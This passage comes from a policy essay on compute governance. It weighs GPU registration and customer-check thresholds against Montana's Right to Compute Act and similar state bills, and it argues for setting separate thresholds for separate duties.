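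The first guardrail is hard to reconcile with a registration threshold of 16 H100s, unless one believes, as Scher and colleagues do, that the alternative may be a catastrophe. The fourth is the easiest to adopt, and BIS could do it by setting a date to review the 12,000,000 TPP threshold. The fifth needs more detail to be of much use. It could entitle customers to a written reason and a quick independent appeal when a provider cuts them off, and require officials to get a court order to see what a customer had computed.

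Low thresholds also push small owners towards the largest providers. A hospital that cannot afford to comply will sell its servers and rent from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which also sell AI services and so compete with some of their customers. Barnett's plan to steer small buyers to the cloud would have the same effect, yet the paper proposing it lists the influence of AI companies among the developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI.

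Some measures could reduce the problem without giving up registration. Several universities could share a cluster and register it once, so dozens of departments would need only one compliance officer. Governments could also limit what providers may learn from customer checks, and forbid them to use that information in their own AI business.

### The right to compute

Some American legislators have tried to protect computing as a right. Montana's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), the first law of its kind, covers state restrictions on the private ownership or lawful use of "computational resources" that infringe citizens' rights to property and free expression. These restrictions must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This is close to strict scrutiny, the hardest test that American courts apply to laws that limit constitutional rights.

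The Act defines a compelling interest as one "of the highest order" that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. Its examples include preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and dealing with nuisances that data centres create. The list is not exhaustive, so a court could decide that keeping chips away from weapons developers also qualifies. Computational resources include hardware of any size. The Act covers limits on their use by the owner "or invitees", which could well include a cloud company's customers.

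Whether an owner's duty would survive a legal challenge depends on how much it restricts. A requirement to report stolen chips would almost certainly survive, because it does not limit what anyone may own or do. A duty to cut off a customer who is committing a crime would almost certainly survive too, because the Act protects only lawful purposes. A rule requiring owners to move every cluster above 16 H100s into a monitored building would be very hard to defend, because the state would have to show that neither a higher threshold nor a lighter duty would be enough.

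The Act doesn't affect federal law, so BIS's rules still apply in Montana. It is also an ordinary statute, which a later legislature can change. The Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) places it in a chapter on state agency actions that affect private property. It will probably constrain agencies and city councils more than the legislature itself.

Several states have considered similar laws. The Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026) reported that bills were advancing in Ohio, New Hampshire and South Carolina. Gizmodo's *Right to Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US* also mentions South Dakota and an Idaho measure that failed in committee. Such laws would make it hard for states to copy New Mexico's plan, but they would not prevent Congress from acting.

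The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, argues that lawful access to computing extends rights people already have, so the government should have to justify limits on it. Pluribus News' *Montana emerges as tech policy leader* traces Montana's law to another free-market think tank, the Frontier Institute, and links it to a movement that wants computing power to be decentralised. Gizmodo stresses that such laws make it harder for states and cities to regulate AI while some of the world's biggest corporations race to build data centres. Both accounts are plausible because the Montana Act has no size limit, so it protects a company with 100,000 GPUs as much as a student with one. A version that protected only small owners would serve decentralisation better and conflict much less with duties on large clusters.

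### Different thresholds for different duties

People favour different thresholds largely because they fear different things. Scher and colleagues, like Barnett, think a single undetected training run could do irreversible harm, so they accept a heavy burden on small owners to prevent one. BIS worries about Chinese companies and armed forces catching up with American ones, so its threshold counts only what restricted companies use. Egan and Heim wanted to cover few enough customers for providers to investigate thoroughly. Supporters of a right to compute fear the government more than the customers and would make the government justify any threshold.

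Much of the conflict comes from using one threshold for every duty. Owners have nothing to report unless chips are stolen, so a duty to report theft could reasonably apply to every owner of a data-centre chip. Registration is most useful for clusters of roughly 100 to 10,000 H100s, because Scher and colleagues think governments could probably find larger clusters without it and would struggle to find smaller ones even if the law required it. Customer checks should depend on how much each customer rents, because a provider that rents one chip each to 10,000 students is less of a concern than one that rents 2,000 chips to a company with no accounts.

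Any threshold for customer checks would also need regular revision, but lowering it automatically as algorithms improved would soon make it unworkable. At Ho and colleagues' rate of improvement, a threshold of 758 H100s would have to fall to about 126 after one year and 21 after two to keep covering the same ability. It would then apply to the university department with 24 chips, and BIS would have to decide whether the ability was still dangerous enough to justify covering owners that small.
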